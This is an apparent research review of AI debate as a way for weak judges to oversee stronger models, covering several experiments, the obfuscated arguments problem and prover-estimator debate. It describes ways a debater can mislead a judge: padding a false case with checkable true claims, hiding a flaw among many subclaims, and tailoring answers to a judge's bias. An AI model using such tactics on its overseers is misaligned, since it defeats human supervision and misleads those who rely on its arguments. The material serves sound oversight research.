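After a debate, judges did about as well as they would have by guessing between the two debaters, one of whom was always right. Gemma-3-4B was right in 41% to 52% of debates, depending on the questions and the debaters, and GPT-4o-mini in 33% to 69%. On average, judges did better when the debaters didn't answer each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that on some of the hardest questions, the difficulty of following a long exchange outweighs its benefit to the judge.

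The last row shows their proposed alternative to debate. The two models look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and each may adopt the other's answer. Once they agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge who always trusted the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the discussion. The method also relies on both models being honest, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are therefore better evidence that weak judges struggle with debates than that discussion can replace supervision.

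With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as debaters, they also added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by how well each answered the questions alone. Debate did 6.3 points worse than discussion with the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 points better with the two stronger groups. A limit on the judge would produce this pattern, but the differences are small and the experiment didn't test debaters of different strengths with the same judge.

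Jiang and colleagues also prove that discussion beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is reliable. The proof assumes that a judge who can't solve any of the problems can only guess between two debaters. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on such a judge being able to do better than guess, as in their prime-counting example, where the judge only has to check one number at the end. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether judging a debate requires being able to solve the problem.

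An obvious remedy is to let the judge check some of the debaters' claims. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debate each of 106 questions about invented countries three times. The debaters could read a page-long description of the country. The judge couldn't, but it could ask another model whether the description supported a particular claim. The table shows how often the false side won.

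| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

A few checks made both judges less accurate. The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from misleading answers to its checks. For example, it checked whether the description stated that a penalty was paid "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, and the checking model answered no, which made the true side look unreliable. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, it checked a true but irrelevant claim from the false side and then trusted that side's whole argument.

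The larger judge was right 98% of the time without checks, so checking could lower its accuracy far more than raise it. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. But a better debater could provoke the smaller judge's mistake on purpose, by filling a false case with true statements that the judge will probably check. That would raise the debater's incorrect rating without changing its correct rating.

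If the judge's ability limits the truth advantage, the advantage should start growing again when a better judge reads the same debates. Training judges on debates made them more accurate in the hidden-text experiments, so it may increase the advantage more than training the debaters further.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A better judge wouldn't help if the debater arguing for the truth can't find the flaw in the opponent's argument either. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a debater breaks an easy question into many hard parts. Both debaters may know that one part is wrong without being able to tell which.

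In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Their example is a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two different primes. The Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The false side claims that the number is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false.

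The opponent now has to choose a range to challenge. In the prime-counting example, the opponent could do the count, so it always knew which half contained the error. Here it can only guess. If it guesses wrong, the false side's claim about that range is true, and so are its answers to any further questions about it. If it guesses right, the false side divides that range into ten again, so the opponent would have to guess right hundreds of times in a row to reach the error.

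The judge can follow every step of this debate and still reach the wrong verdict. Rejecting all such arguments wouldn't solve the problem, because a debater defending a number that really is prime could make the same argument.

More capable debaters might make the problem worse if their ability to build arguments with hidden flaws improves faster than their ability to find those flaws. Self-play wouldn't prevent this, because an equally capable opponent can still miss the flaw. The Elo rating for arguing the incorrect side would then catch up with the rating for arguing the correct side. The same would happen with a limited judge, but in this case replacing the judge wouldn't help.

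How often this would happen in practice is unclear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation arose on its own in the earlier experiments Barnes described, which they take as a sign that debaters may tend toward it in some settings. The experiments that rated debaters were unlikely to detect it, because their debaters wrote a few short arguments, often about a story they could search for the relevant passage, so a capable opponent could usually find the flaw in an argument.

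### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks the problem into parts, and the other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
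3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
4. If those probabilities imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains points for having predicted the direction of the difference and loses points for having predicted the wrong one.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats until the judge can check a subclaim directly.

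In the example of the large number, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims about ranges is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is then 90% likely to be true, but the claim that the number is prime is certainly false, because it is true only if all ten are. These estimates are consistent, so the prover can't gain by pointing out a contradiction.

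The prover can still pick one of the ten claims and say 90% is too low. If the judge could check it, the prover would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the tenth time, averaging zero. It could do better only if it knew which range contained the factor. The prover also earns points when its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability, so its best strategy is to give the correct answer.

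The method works less well for true arguments that depend on every step. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but a dishonest estimator says that one of them is false. The estimator is completely wrong about the original claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error shrinks to one point, so the honest prover has almost nothing to gain by the time the judge checks a claim.

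Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. A proof with nine necessary steps has a ρ of 9, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to 9%. Suppose instead that six of nine studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most of them do. At least two of those six would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is only 3.

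The protocol multiplies the points at stake by ρ in every round to compensate for shrinking errors, but the number of debates needed for a useful training signal still grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With five levels, that is 243 for the argument about studies and 59,049 for the proof.

An honest prover wins points against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim correctly. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator that needs only moderately more computation can keep its average gain small, whether or not its argument is stable. Unstable arguments can therefore make the method less useful without making it less safe, because the method rejects some correct answers but doesn't reward false ones. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

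These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. They also assume that the judge makes no systematic errors on the simplest claims. The computation the estimator needs grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a step, so each step can have only a few. The proof that a good estimator exists relies on a procedure that would need the right answers to run, so it doesn't show that training would find one.

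The paper contains no experiments, so we don't yet know whether language models would behave this way. If they did, hiding flaws would no longer raise a debater's incorrect rating. Its correct rating might also stay low on questions where the only available arguments are long proofs. For such questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

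### Arguing for what the debater believes

Debaters may be better at arguing for what they believe than for what is true. The two are hard to tell apart when a capable model is usually right, because it usually believes the true answer. But if the model believes the false answer, it would argue well for that answer, and the copy assigned the true answer would have to defend something it doesn't believe.

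Suppose a model gains 100 rating points from arguing for the truth and another 200 from arguing for what it believes. On questions where the model is right, its truth advantage is 300 points and the judge is right 85% of the time. On questions where it is wrong, its truth advantage is −100 points and the judge is right 36% of the time. If the model is right on 80% of questions, the judge is right on 75% overall. If a better-informed model is right on 90%, the judge's accuracy rises to 80%, even though the model still gains only 100 points from arguing for the truth.

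The truth advantage would grow with more capable models, but only while they kept becoming better informed. An experimenter might mistake this growth for an effect of better debating. Debate would still mislead judges on the questions the models get wrong.

Carro and colleagues tested whether belief affects persuasiveness, using moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They asked four models roughly 300 questions, repeating each one five times and also rewording it. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Then they gave each model one rating for arguing in line with its beliefs and another for arguing against them. All four had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed.

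This may be due more to the judge than to the debaters. Many of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, have an answer that most models would accept. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates, favored the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing or which sides they took. If that was also the answer the debaters believed, this preference alone could produce a gap of nearly 300 rating points.

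Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments in which the same model argued for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may take more elaboration, as lying does for people. But if those arguments were better and still lost, the judge was probably influenced more by the answer than by how well the model defended it.

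The belief gap also does not clearly depend on skill, though four models are too few to show a trend. In debates where the models took turns, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both had relatively small gaps, although o3's overall rating was by far the highest and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was well below average.

Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show how well a debater argues when it is sincerely wrong. Jiang and colleagues' debates come closer to testing this, since each model defended an answer it had reached itself and in every debate one of them was wrong. The true side had no advantage on average. But the judges were also very weak and the questions very hard, so the debaters' sincerity may not have been the cause.

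Experimenters could separate the effects of belief and truth by recording what each debater believes on questions with known answers. They could then fit four ratings, for true answers the debater believes, true answers it disbelieves, false answers it believes and false answers it disbelieves. If only belief mattered, a model's correct rating would be no higher than its incorrect rating when comparing answers it believes, or when comparing answers it disbelieves.

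Training debaters to win could also weaken the effect of belief and so raise their incorrect rating on the questions they understand best.

### Persuasion that works for either answer

Some persuasive skills, such as a confident tone, a clear structure and a sense of what the judge wants to hear, can help a debater argue for either a correct or an incorrect answer. If better debaters mainly improve at these skills, their ratings for arguing each side rise by the same amount and the truth advantage does not change.

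Models already adapt to the person they are trying to persuade. Carro and colleagues described to models a judge likely to disagree with them, then let the models choose which answer to defend. The models often switched to the answer the judge would prefer, but seldom did so when they knew nothing about the judge. A model that chooses its side this way follows the judge's bias, which favors the truth only if the judge already leans toward the right answer.

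Much of the evidence about persuasive AI comes from settings in which one model argues and nobody replies. These settings resemble consultancy, where Khan and colleagues' judge became less accurate as persuasiveness rose, which didn't happen in debate. Evidence that a model can persuade people of false claims is therefore a reason to worry about what it might do unopposed, but it can't show what would happen if an equally persuasive model argued the other side.

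The results from Carro and colleagues illustrate the difference. Their judge favored the same answer to a question in about 85% of debates where both models wrote at once, but in only 78% of consultancies. A consultant arguing alone seems to have changed the judge's mind more easily than a debater facing an opponent. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge made 24 decisions per question in the debates and eight in the consultancies. Fewer decisions tend to make a judge look more consistent by chance, so the real difference may be larger.

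One-sided experiments could still provide some evidence about the truth advantage if they compared the same model's success with true and false claims, but the result might not hold in a debate. An opponent could expose an invented statistic, which would hurt the false side more than the true side. But the opponent might be able to counter a warm tone or a flattering appeal to the judge's values only by using the same tactics, and the effects would then cancel out.

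### When better models don't make better debaters

Skill at a particular task can also level off while a model's general ability keeps rising. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's task rating as a function of its general ability. The rating is flat while the model is too weak for the task, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again when there is nothing more to gain.

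As debaters become more skilled, their persuasiveness could level off at different points for true and false answers. Once a debater can always find the sentence in a story that settles the question, further skill may not help it defend the true answer, but might still help it explain that sentence away when defending the false one. The invented ratings below illustrate what would happen in that case.

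| General ability | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | +100 | −100 | 200 | 76% |
| 1200 | +300 | 0 | 300 | 85% |
| 1400 | +300 | +100 | 200 | 76% |

Each model in the table would beat the one above it. An experimenter who tested only the first two would conclude that stronger debaters make judges more accurate, and one who tested only the last two would conclude the opposite.

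Engels and colleagues tested debate with 13 models, using their Chatbot Arena ratings, which ranged from 1103 to 1377, as a measure of general ability. The models debated 20 questions from each of four collections, including QuALITY and TruthfulQA. The more capable models had higher judge ratings on three of the four collections, but their debater ratings were about the same as those of the less capable models.

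Engels and colleagues rated debaters against judges, not against each other, and the judge won by choosing the correct answer. A flat debater rating means that judges were about equally accurate whichever model argued. The more capable models may still have been more persuasive. The researchers regard the flat rating as a natural result of having debaters oppose each other, and as good news, since extremely persuasive debaters might not make a specialized judge less accurate.

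The same result is discouraging for the claim that the truth advantage grows with debater skill. More capable debaters didn't mislead judges more often, but they didn't help them either, even on QuALITY, where Khan and colleagues had found that judge accuracy rose with debater strength. However, with only 20 questions per collection, the accuracy of a single judge with a single debater has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Averaging over judges reduces this error less than one might expect, because they all judged the same questions. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in accuracy.

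The same flat line would also appear if the models kept improving equally on both sides of the debate, so it can't show that debating skill had reached a ceiling. Engels and colleagues demonstrated such a ceiling, but in a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy. Matching the debaters against each other would distinguish the two possibilities, since the more capable models would win more often only if debating skill were still improving.

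### The case for growth

The main reason to expect the truth advantage to grow with debater skill is that skill can't create facts that support a false answer. A more capable debater on the true side can search more of the evidence and notice more of its opponent's mistakes. Skill also helps the false side choose better evidence, but its opponent may be able to check every detail it adds. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, the true side's poor choice of quotations contributed to most of the human judges' mistakes, which suggests that the true side had room to improve.

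Jiang and colleagues' experiment also offers some support, despite the poor results for debate. They repeated it with questions chosen so that each model in a pair was right about half the time. If the models had adopted each other's answers regardless of the arguments, they would have been right about half the time, but accuracy after the discussion was between 60% and 77% on two of the three question collections, GPQA and SuperGPQA. The judge nearly always accepted the answer the models agreed on, so these figures mostly reflect which answer convinced the models.

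The better arguments therefore seem to have been on the side of the truth, at least for an audience able to follow them. However, the models were cooperating, and neither was trying to hide a weakness in its case. Accuracy was only 34% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, the third and hardest collection. When a question is near the limit of what the models can understand, the correct answer may have no advantage even among experts.

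The truth advantage is most likely to grow with debater skill when the true side still has useful evidence to find, the opponent can locate the flaws in a false argument, and the judge can check the point that decides the debate. All three conditions hold more often for questions about a short story than for questions about a long proof or a large computer program.

If the truth advantage really grows with skill, the correct rating should rise faster than the incorrect rating. A fall in the incorrect rating alone would not be enough to show growth. Experimenters can also measure the two gains directly by replacing one debater at a time with a stronger model, first on the true side and then on the false side, and keeping the original opponent each time. The truth advantage grows if the stronger model gains more rating points on the true side than on the false side.
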